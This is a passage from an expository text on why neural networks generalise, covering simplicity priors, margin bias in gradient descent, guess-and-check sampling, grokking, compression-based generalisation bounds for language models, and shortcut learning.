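| Copy of $x_1$ | 4.8% | 6.25% |
| 1 only if both bits are 1 | 1.5% | 6.25% |
| 1 if the bits differ | 0% | 6.25% |

Suppose a training set labels 00, 01 and 10 as 0. Two functions fit, "always 0" and "1 only if both bits are 1". If we draw parameters at random until they fit the data, the unit outputs 0 on the unseen input 11 with probability $0.277/(0.277+0.0146)$, or 95%. A uniform choice between the two functions would give 50%.

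This calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule. For a function that fits the training set $S$,

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Functions that don't fit get probability zero. The data therefore remove functions but don't change the relative probabilities of those that remain, which come entirely from the prior.

### Strong and weak preferences for simple functions

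Mingard and colleagues randomly drew the parameters of a network with ten layers of 40 units 100 million times to estimate its prior, which is the probability that random parameters produce each yes/no function of 7 bits. They wrote each function as a string of 128 output bits and measured its complexity with a formula based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which gives low values to repetitive strings. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

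With tanh activations, increasing the spread $\sigma_w$ of the random initial weights weakened this preference. At $\sigma_w=1$ the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At $\sigma_w=8$ the network was in what physicists call a chaotic regime, and complex functions were much more common.

They then trained both versions to zero error on 64 strings and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random initialisations. On simple targets, the network with $\sigma_w=1$ made far fewer errors than the one with $\sigma_w=8$. On very complex targets, both did badly. Choosing uniformly among the fitting functions gave chance-level accuracy on all targets. The function that training returned most often was typically simpler than the target at $\sigma_w=1$ and more complex at $\sigma_w=8$.

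Both versions had the same layers and activations, so the prior depends on the distribution of the initial weights as well as the architecture. This distribution matters less for ReLU networks, since changing $\sigma_w$ hardly affected their prior.

### Why the prior has to fall so fast

Even at $\sigma_w=8$, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this didn't make up for the much larger number of complex functions. About $2^K$ functions have a complexity of $K$ bits, so the probability of drawing *some* function of complexity $K$ is about $2^K P(f)$, where $P(f)$ is the probability of drawing a single such function $f$.

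Suppose $P(f)$ is proportional to $2^{-K/2}$, and compare functions with $K=20$ bits and $K=100$ bits. Each 20-bit function is $2^{40}$ times as probable as each 100-bit function, but there are $2^{80}$ times as many 100-bit functions. A random draw is therefore $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as likely to give a 100-bit function as a 20-bit one. If $P(f)$ is proportional to $2^{-K}$ instead, the two effects cancel and every complexity is equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at $\sigma_w=1$, and one that strongly favoured complex functions at $\sigma_w=8$.

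For example, suppose the target has a complexity of 40 bits and the prior is flat over about 128 levels of complexity. The target's prior probability is then about $2^{-40}/128=2^{-47}$. A function unrelated to the target matches 64 labels by chance with probability $2^{-64}$, so the functions that do so have a combined prior probability of at most about $2^{-64}$. After training on 64 strings, the target is over 100,000 times as probable as all of these functions combined. Under a uniform prior, they would together be $2^{64}$ times as probable as the target.

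Functions that nearly agree with the target are harder to exclude. One that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ independently drawn examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is about 0.001 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and $m=64$. Mingard and colleagues used this factor to predict the complexity of the functions that training would return:

$$P(K\mid S)\ \propto\ P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\epsilon)^m\big\rangle_K.$$

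Here $P(K)$ is the measured prior over complexities, and the brackets denote an average over the five most accurate functions found at complexity $K$. The predictions matched the main trends in networks trained by a variant of stochastic gradient descent, for three target functions, several training-set sizes and both values of $\sigma_w$.

Random sampling therefore predicts much about trained networks, at least for this small problem. But the comparison groups functions by complexity, so it can't show whether gradient descent finds some functions more often than others of equal complexity. The researchers couldn't calculate a prediction for MNIST and CIFAR-10, though a larger $\sigma_w$ raised the test error there too.

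### Gradient descent and large margins

Even in a linear model, gradient descent can be biased toward some fits over others. In the regression example, it found the shortest weight vector that fit the data. In classification, it tends toward boundaries far from the data.

Take a classifier that outputs the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and two training examples, $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(0,-2)$ with label $-1$. It classifies both correctly whenever $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive. For the loss we use $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$, which the cross-entropy approaches once the classifier is confident of the correct label. Summed over the examples, this is $e^{-w_1}+e^{-2w_2}$. If gradient descent starts at zero and takes very small steps, the weights follow

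$$w_1=\ln(1+t),\qquad w_2=\tfrac12\ln(1+4t),$$

where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps.

| $t$ | Near 0 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_2/w_1$ | 2 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Distance from the boundary to the nearest example | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Training error is zero from the first step, but the loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. The example with the smaller $y\,w\cdot x$ has the larger loss and a growing share of the gradient, which turns the boundary away from it until both examples are equally far from the boundary. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is the *margin*, and 0.89 is the largest margin possible here for a line through the origin. The choice of boundary affects predictions even though training error is zero throughout. The input $(3,-4)$ gets the label $-1$ at $t=1$ and $+1$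 at $t=100$.

Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that this happens for linear classifiers whenever some weight vector classifies every example correctly (described in Peleg and Hein, 2024, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*). Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, list related results showing that other combinations of training method and loss favour large margins, small norms, low rank or flat regions of the loss. They also question whether a property of one combination is the main reason networks generalise, since networks do so with many different optimisers and losses.

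### Drawing weights until they fit

*Guess and check* finds a fitting function without gradient descent. We draw all the parameters at random, keep them if the network fits the training set, and otherwise draw again. If the resulting networks predict well, their success is due to the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

In 2023 Chiang, Ni and colleagues argued in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimiser. They found that, with few training examples, several methods without gradients reached about the same test accuracy as stochastic gradient descent. They proposed the *volume hypothesis*: among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that predict well occupy a much larger volume than those that predict badly.

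A short calculation shows how random weights can generalise. Suppose the labels contain no errors, and let $p$ be the probability that a random draw computes the target. The target always fits. A function with a true error above $\epsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$. So the probability that guess and check returns a function with an error above $\epsilon$, averaged over training sets, is at most

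$$\frac{e^{-\epsilon n}}{p}.$$

For $p=2^{-40}$, 324 examples are enough to make this less than 1% for $\epsilon=0.1$. The number of parameters affects the bound only through $p$.

Madhow and Wang proved a bound of this type for deep ReLU networks. Suppose a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the target closely, and we draw random fitting weights for a larger network of width $W$ and depth $D$. The large network can reproduce the small one using $w$ units in each layer, provided those units receive almost no input from the others. This restricts about $wW$ weights per layer and leaves the weights into the other units nearly free. With $w=10$ and $W=1{,}000$, it restricts about 10,000 of the million weights in a layer. The probability that the output on a new input differs from the target by more than a chosen tolerance is then at most $wdWD/n$, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

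They also allowed some labels to be wrong. Their proof adds narrow spikes to the small network to fit those labels, much as the bumps did for the fitted line. If a fraction $q$ of the labels is wrong, the bound becomes roughly $Wq$ for suitable depths and sample sizes. With a width of 1,000, the bound is useful only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, so it doesn't explain why the image networks predicted well after fitting many wrong labels.

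### Experiments with few examples, and a theorem about width

Guess and check is practical only for tiny training sets. If each label were guessed uniformly at random, fitting 16 examples from two classes would take about 65,000 draws on average, and fitting 30 examples from ten classes would take $10^{30}$.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. They used each method to collect 2,000 networks that fit the images. The networks were LeNets, a small convolutional type.

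| Method | Initial weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Uniform between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues used | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Standard scaling by layer size | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number leaves the predicted classes unchanged. In gradient descent, however, large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient are tiny as soon as the network fits the data, and training almost stops while the margin is still small. Peleg and Hein concluded that the near-tie reported by Chiang and colleagues came from a poor initialisation. When they ran gradient descent from networks found by guess and check, test accuracy improved in almost every case, even though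 those networks already had zero training error.

Wider networks gave better results with gradient descent but made little difference to guess and check. Deeper networks made guess and check worse, and gradient descent either got worse too or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for training sets this small.

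Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that width can make guess and check useless. They studied matrix factorisation, in which the product of several weight matrices has to reproduce a hidden matrix from a few measurements of it. Consider a $2\times2$ matrix

$$M_{ij}=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{l=1}^k a_{il}\,b_{lj}$$

with random $a$ and $b$, and suppose we know every entry except $M_{22}$. If the width $k$ is 1, the known entries determine the missing one, since $M_{22}=M_{12}M_{21}/M_{11}$. As $k$ grows, each entry becomes a sum of many independent terms, and the four entries approach independent normal variables. The known entries then carry no information about $M_{22}$, and a random fit predicts it no better than a draw that ignores the data.

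Alexander and colleagues proved this for a range of activations, including tanh. For two-layer linear factorisations, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights succeeds at any width if the hidden matrix has low rank and the measurements are suitable, so gradient descent is provably better than guess and check in this setting. Greater depth, unlike greater width, helps guess and check here. A normalised product of many random matrices is usually close to a rank-one matrix, so guess and check recovers a rank-one target almost perfectly when the factorisation is deep enough. This contradicts the trend that Peleg and Hein saw in image networks, and the two theorems use slightly different random weights, so neither gives a general rule for width or depth.

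The width theorem does not contradict Madhow and Wang's bound, which also grows with $W$. If we widen the network and keep the number of examples fixed, their bound eventually exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### Counting networks with binary weights

Other evidence supported the volume hypothesis. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from molecular dynamics to estimate how much parameter space corresponds to each level of test performance. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Yang's team found that typical parameter settings with low training loss often predicted as well as carefully optimised networks, or better, though in one example this advantage disappeared for wide networks. Yang's team used large training sets, whereas Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples in their comparisons with guess and check. Pakman and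 colleagues therefore examined sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes.

They restricted every weight to $+1$ or $-1$, so a network with $N$ weights has exactly $2^N$ settings. Their base network has 75,958 weights. They wanted $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. Checking all the settings is impossible, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm:

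1. Start with the same estimate of $g$ for every pair $(A,Q)$, and with some setting of the weights.
2. Flip a few weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new pair $(A',Q')$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\{1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\}$, using the current estimates.
4. Multiply the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands by a factor, initially $e\approx2.718$.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue until it is almost 1.

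At first, a walk visits pairs with many settings more often, which raises their estimates and makes later moves to them less likely. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the slowest case took 645 hours.

Among the settings that fit every training image, the counts peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so random sampling by guess and check would almost certainly return a setting with that accuracy. The table compares this peak with the test accuracy of gradient descent on the full training set for the base network. Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing instead of digits. The last column divides the test error of random sampling by that of gradient descent.

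| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

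Weights chosen at random from those that fit 600 MNIST training examples reach 75% test accuracy, against 10% for guessing, so the architecture is strongly biased toward functions that generalize even without gradient descent. Gradient descent adds to this bias at every training set size tested. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows, and suggest that this reconciles the earlier experiments.

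It is unclear from these results whether random sampling and gradient descent would become equally good with more data. The accuracy gap in percentage points shrinks between 30 and 600 images for all three networks on both datasets, but it has to shrink eventually if both methods approach 100%. The ratio of random sampling's errors to gradient descent's falls on Fashion-MNIST and rises on MNIST for all three networks. With 600 MNIST digits, random sampling makes more than twice as many errors as gradient descent.

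In this experiment, gradient descent on the full training set scored higher than mini-batch gradient descent in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the optimiser's advantage probably didn't come from the randomness of mini-batches.

Pakman and colleagues stress that binary weights and moderate sizes differ from ordinary practice, and that they don't aim to model large-scale training. Their wider networks also predicted better under random sampling, unlike Peleg and Hein's. Six hundred images are about 1% of MNIST, and nobody can run guess and check on a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated a chance of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ of drawing a network that behaves almost like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model. They think real training probably doesn't sample parameters exactly according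 to Bayes' rule. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which the chance of ending up in a region of low loss is proportional to the region's volume, and the optimiser determines where within the region training stops.

### More data changes which fits are easy to find

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, estimated volumes around ordinary trained networks. They moved from the trained parameters in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the training loss exceeded a threshold. This method measures only the region that straight lines from those parameters can reach, so it underestimates the full volume, but the differences between networks were very large.

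A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 600 of them. It predicts far better than a network trained only on those 600, but occupies a much smaller volume of parameter space when volume is measured by the loss on the 600 digits alone. Functions that fit a small training set and generalise well therefore exist, but gradient descent doesn't find them. Fan and colleagues found that adding data shrank almost all the volumes, and that those of poorly generalising networks shrank faster. Networks trained with additional, wrongly labelled images had even smaller volumes, which may explain why ordinary training doesn't find networks that generalise that badly.

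These results support the volume hypothesis as a description of what training finds for a given dataset. They contradict the common idea that the flatter of two fits always predicts better, where the flatter fit is the one whose parameters can move further without raising the loss.

### How much of the starting point survives training

The initial weight spread changed the functions that Mingard and colleagues' networks learned, but this effect depends on the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 25 scales of initial weights and ten seeds per scale. The table gives the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales when training with mini-batches of 128 images.

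| Training method | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, same learning rate | 4.3 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, ten times the learning rate and strong weight decay | 0.3 |
| Standard tuned recipe with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images | 0.0 |

With the low learning rate, training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale of the initial weights, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 barely changed this difference. Under the standard recipe, test accuracy was 94.2% regardless of scale.

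Das and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, whether from weight decay or from the optimiser's finite, noisy steps, that accumulates during training and gradually removes the influence of the initial scale. The prior at initialisation is therefore a poor guide to the final function unless we also know the training procedure. But Das and colleagues varied only the scale, so other effects of the starting point may persist.

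### Grokking: a late change of function

A network can also change from one fitting function to another during training. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described this in small networks that learned tables of arithmetic, and named it *grokking*. One task was addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around after 96, so that $60+50=13$. The network is trained on only some of the 9,409 pairs of numbers. It soon gets every training pair right while failing on most of the others. After many more steps with little visible progress, its accuracy on the other pairs rises abruptly to nearly 100%.

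A lookup table and the rule of addition fit the training pairs equally well. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small trained network implements the rule. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles, and it combines the angles with identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Angles repeat after a full turn, which produces the wrapping. The network built this mechanism gradually, before its accuracy suddenly rose.

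Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained the change in 2023 by the *efficiency* of the two solutions. The rule takes longer to learn but produces the same outputs with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. Memorising requires larger weights with every additional example, while the rule does not.

We can reproduce this in a model with $n$ training examples, all with the desired output 1. The output on training example $i$ is $r+b_i$, where the memory weight $b_i$ affects only that example and the rule strength $r$ affects every input, so the output on an unseen input is $r$. We write $r=0.1\,uv$, a product of two parameters, as in a two-layer network.

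For $n=50$, memorising everything means $b_i=1$ for every example, and the squared parameters add up to 50. Using only the rule requires $uv=10$, and with $u=v=\sqrt{10}$ the squares add up to 20. The smallest possible sum is 18, which comes from combining the two, with $r=0.8$ and every $b_i=0.2$. With ten examples or fewer, memorising everything gives the smallest sum.

Now let gradient descent minimise

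$$\tfrac12\sum_i(1-r-b_i)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Big(u^2+v^2+\sum_i b_i^2\Big)$$

with $n=50$ and $\lambda=0.001$, starting from $b_i=0$ and equal values of $u$ and $v$ that make $r=10^{-8}$. As before, $t$ is the step size times the number of steps.

| $t$ | 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on training examples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
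| Output on unseen inputs | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The memory weights fit the data by $t=10$. The rule starts slowly because the gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$, the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $u$, and both $u$ and $v$ are tiny. Weight decay then keeps shrinking the memory weights slightly, which leaves a small error on every training example. All 50 errors push $r$ in the same direction, so it grows and replaces most of the memory. If we count an output above 0.5 as correct, accuracy on unseen inputs jumps from 0 to 100% just after $t=2{,}000$, even though $r$ rises smoothly. Without weight decay, $r$ would stay near 0.0002.

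The model also predicts that the change can reverse. If we cut the training set to eight examples after the rule has taken over, memorising again becomes more efficient than the rule, and $r$ slowly falls back towards zero. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal, which they called ungrokking, in real networks and observed it when they continued training on fewer examples. The result is good evidence for their account, because other explanations of the delay gave no reason to expect it.

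Efficiency under weight decay explains some cases of grokking, but not all. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues showed in 2023 that a two-layer network can grok under plain gradient descent without any regularisation. They attributed the delay to a transition from "lazy" training, in which the parameters barely move and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, to "rich" training, in which the features change. The linear classifier above shows another way to get a late change without weight decay, since its prediction for $(3,-4)$ changed long after it had fitted both examples.

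Grokking also complicates the volume hypothesis. Fan and colleagues report that in modular arithmetic the network moves steadily from a flat region to a sharp one as it groks. Training therefore moves from a fit with a large local volume to one that has a smaller local volume but predicts better, the opposite of what we would expect under the hypothesis. But this compares only the volume around individual networks. Networks in many separate small regions could compute the rule, and those regions could together take up more space than the region the network left.

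## Does a preference for simple functions explain good predictions?

In the grokking experiments, weight decay moved small networks from a lookup table to the rule of addition, which needed smaller weights and was also correct. Many researchers think networks predict well in general for a similar reason, namely that training tends to return simple functions and simple functions tend to be right. Mingard and colleagues' measurements support the claim that networks are biased toward simple functions. Wilson argues for the separate claim that simple functions provably predict well.

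### Preferring without excluding

Designers can build an assumption into a network by excluding the functions that violate it. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image, so it can't easily learn a separate rule for cats in the top left corner. Wilson calls this a restriction bias. He recommends a *soft inductive bias* instead, which leaves every function available but makes training select some over others that fit equally well. If the assumption is only roughly true, enough data can then override it.

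Wilson compared three ways of fitting a curve to between 10 and 100 points. He used a quadratic, a polynomial of degree 15, and a second polynomial of degree 15 that penalised higher powers of $x$ more heavily. The points came from a quadratic, a polynomial of degree 15 or a cosine. Over 100 repetitions, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two for every target and every amount of data. Wilson also cites work on molecules, where a soft preference for functions unaffected by rotation worked as well as building the symmetry in. On data with only an approximate symmetry, the soft preference worked much better.

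In both examples, a person chose the preference to suit the problem. An ordinary network has whatever preference its architecture and training happen to produce, so explaining its good predictions requires a more general argument.

### The countable-hypothesis bound

Before looking at any data, we list the functions that training could return and give each function $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$. The list may be infinite, but the probabilities must add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every function on the list satisfies

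$$R(h)\le\widehat R_S(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

As before, $R$ is the true risk and $\widehat R_S$ the empirical risk on $n$ independent examples. $\Delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible losses, which is 1 for error rates. The term $\ln(1/P(h))$ is smaller for functions that we considered more probable in advance.

The proof follows the one for uniform convergence, except that each function gets its own limit $t$ on the gap. We set the probability from Hoeffding's inequality, $e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}$, equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solve for $t$, which gives the square root above. Over all the functions, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. If $N$ functions have equal priors, then $\ln(1/P(h))=\ln N$, and the bound matches the uniform convergence bound apart from a small constant.

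Wilson uses a prior that halves with every extra bit of Kolmogorov complexity, $P(h)=2^{-K(h)}$, where the shortest program for $h$ may take the architecture as given. Nobody can compute $K(h)$ in general, but any compressed file gives an upper limit. If we can store the network in $C$ bits, then

$$\ln\frac1{P(h)}\le C\ln2+2\ln C,$$

where the last term covers the cost of recording the file's length. With a million examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the gap in error rate is as follows:

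| Compressed size in bits | Bits per example | Generalisation gap at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 1.86 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last bound is useless. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so even a network with a billion parameters gets the bound of 0.19 if it compresses to 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes).

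Unlike the uniform convergence bounds, this one can be lower for true labels than for random ones. A function that reproduces random labels from ten classes takes about 3.3 bits per example to describe, so the bound is above 1 for any number of examples. A function that reproduces true labels may take far fewer bits.

For a mixture of true and wrong labels, the bound is much higher than the error networks achieve. Suppose there are two classes and 15% of the labels are flipped at random. Recording which labels were flipped takes about 0.61 bits per example, so for a function that fits every label the bound can't be lower than 0.46, even if the true pattern takes no bits to describe. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. In several of Mallinar and colleagues' experiments, the error on correctly labelled images was close to the fraction of flipped labels, which here would mean an error of about 0.26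 on test labels with the same noise. Bounds of this type allow benign overfitting, which Wilson says they characterise, but they leave most of the good performance in this example unexplained.

### Bounds for real networks

The bounds can be tighter for networks trained on clean data. Wilson cites a 2022 result showing that, with at least 95% probability, a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters has a true error of at most 16.6%.

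Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first useful bounds for language models. They had to solve three problems. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so they counted whole documents as examples. The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

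$$p=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}}+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Every token then has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss can't exceed $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits per token. With $V=50{,}257$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this limit is about 19 bits.

The third problem was size, so they trained only a short list of numbers. A random matrix, fixed in advance, expands this list into small adjustments to the network's weights, whose random starting values were also fixed in advance. Only the list needs storing, and they rounded its numbers and compressed them. The table compares a model of 124 million parameters trained this way with one of the same architecture trained normally.

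| | Compressed training | Normal training | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on loss, bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured loss on held-out text | 10.53 | 4.35 | 15.62 |
| Bound on errors in the most likely token | 96.41% | 100% | over 99.99% |
| Bound on errors in the 100 most likely tokens | 58.34% | 100% | 99.80% |

The compressed model provably does better than uniform guessing, but so does a rule that always predicts the most common token. Lotfi and colleagues report that the compressed model's text is often ungrammatical. The normally trained model predicts far better, but the bound for it is useless. Wilson responds to this kind of criticism by saying that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, but here the difference is 6 bits per token.

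Unlike bounds based on the number of parameters, these bounds didn't get worse as the models grew. Four larger models, with 354 to 849 million parameters, had loss bounds between 11.95 and 12.10. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models find more compressible solutions. However, the improvement over 12.12 is small, and the bound for the 100 most likely tokens was slightly worse for all four. The researchers tuned the larger models less thoroughly, so better bounds may be possible.

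Their training text has over 9 billion tokens but far fewer documents, so counting documents makes $n$ much smaller. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead. According to Wilson, the newer bounds cover models with billions of parameters and no longer require training in a small subspace.

### Simple functions and small classes

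Sterkenburg and colleagues object to calling any of this an explanation by simplicity. In classical learning theory, a class of functions is simple if it has low capacity, and a theorem connects low capacity to a small generalisation gap. The newer accounts call a single function simple because it has small weights, is smooth or compresses well. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single functions. They argue that using the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer the simpler explanation.

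A simple class of functions can consist entirely of complicated ones. Suppose we fill 1,000 lookup tables with random labels and let training choose only among them. Each table is about as complicated as a function can be, but with 10,000 examples the gap between training and test error is at most 0.023, the same limit as for any other class of 1,000 functions.

A class can also look simple and have infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter. If we use the sign of the output as the label, the inputs 0.1 and 0.01 can get any pair of labels:

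| $\alpha$ | Label of 0.1 | Label of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | + | + |
| $11\pi$ | − | + |
| $101\pi$ | + | − |
| $111\pi$ | − | − |

The pattern continues with 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, so there is no limit to the number of inputs that this family can label in every possible way.

Another problem is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Wilson answers that a compiler from one language to another typically takes kilobytes at most, whereas datasets can run to terabytes. But the choice of language matters for smaller datasets. Adding a ten-kilobyte compiler, or 80,000 bits, would raise the bound in the example above from 0.19 to 0.25. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, those 80,000 bits alone would give a bound of 0.74.

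Wilson's bound gives a guarantee for a single function, but that function can still predict badly, so the bound is not the missing theorem. Suppose we design a programming language in which the one-bit program "0" stands for $T$, a lookup table of random labels, and every other program is an ordinary one with a "1" in front. Then $P(T)=\tfrac12$, and with a million examples the gap between $T$'s error on the training set and on new examples is at most 0.0014, compared with 0.19 for the compressed network. This guarantee is correct because we chose $T$ before seeing the data, but it means only that $T$ will do about equally badly on both.

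The theorem holds for any prior fixed in advance, including priors that favour complex functions. But the bound is useful only if the prior gives a high probability to some function that fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues likewise point out that compression bounds in general are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the problem.

There are fewer than $2^{100{,}001}$ programs of at most 100,000 bits, and uniform convergence over this class also gives the bound of 0.19. A short description therefore matters because it shows that the function belongs to a small class that we could have specified before seeing the data.

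This supports the objection to the word "simplicity", but it doesn't make Wilson's bound worse than the classical ones, which also guarantee low error only if the class contains a good function. Someone who has trained a network to low training error and compressed it to a small file can apply the bound without assuming that the world is simple, provided that the examples are independent. The theorem doesn't explain why real data so often allow such a network.

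### Why would real data suit the prior?

Sterkenburg and colleagues sketch three possible answers and endorse none of them.

The boldest assumption is that the world itself is simple. They cite the philosopher E. K. Chen, who proposes as a basic principle of induction that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. They find an assumption this general hard to believe. The success of machine learning can't be used to defend it either, because the assumption is supposed to explain that success.

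A more modest answer is that people make the data simple. They decide what to measure, then sort the data into categories and standardise it, which may leave patterns that a learning method can easily find. This is plausible for curated, labelled photographs, but less so for text copied from the internet with little processing.

The last option is to give up on a general principle and look for an explanation in each domain. Robert Batterman and James Woodward did this for photographs in 2025, arguing that photographs have statistical regularities, such as correlations among many pixels and power laws, that deep networks are well suited to finding. I think this is the most promising of the three options, because the preferences that help on photographs don't help equally on other tasks.

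### When the simplest predictor is a shortcut

A shortcut is a simple pattern in a dataset that the designers didn't intend the network to use. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes networks that rely on the background or texture of an image, and so label the same object differently in different surroundings. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of reliance on shortcuts. They point out that psychologists and educators know of related problems in animals and students.

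In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong the preference for simple features can be. They built datasets in which every feature alone predicted the label perfectly. One threshold on the simple feature separated the two classes, while a complex feature required four because the classes alternated in five bands. To see which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values with those of other randomly chosen examples.

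When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Scrambling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

The same happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed handwritten 0s above photographs of cars and handwritten 1s above photographs of trucks. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, though one of them, GoogLeNet, classified the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

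The compression bound can't reveal this problem. A function that reads only the digit makes no errors on the training distribution, and it probably has a shorter description than one that recognises trucks. It therefore gets the better guarantee, but that guarantee no longer applies once the digits and vehicles stop matching.

The preference can also cause errors on the training distribution. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. Networks of six different sizes still relied on the simple feature and reached only 94% to 95% test accuracy. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they also fitted most of the exceptions, but in a way that didn't carry over to new examples. Averaging several networks didn't remove the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network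 on inputs altered to mislead it.

These datasets are artificial, partly because it is hard to define a feature in ordinary images. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can do harm when the data contain no obvious shortcut. A network may do worse on the group whose examples are more complex for it, even when the dataset contains equal numbers from two groups.

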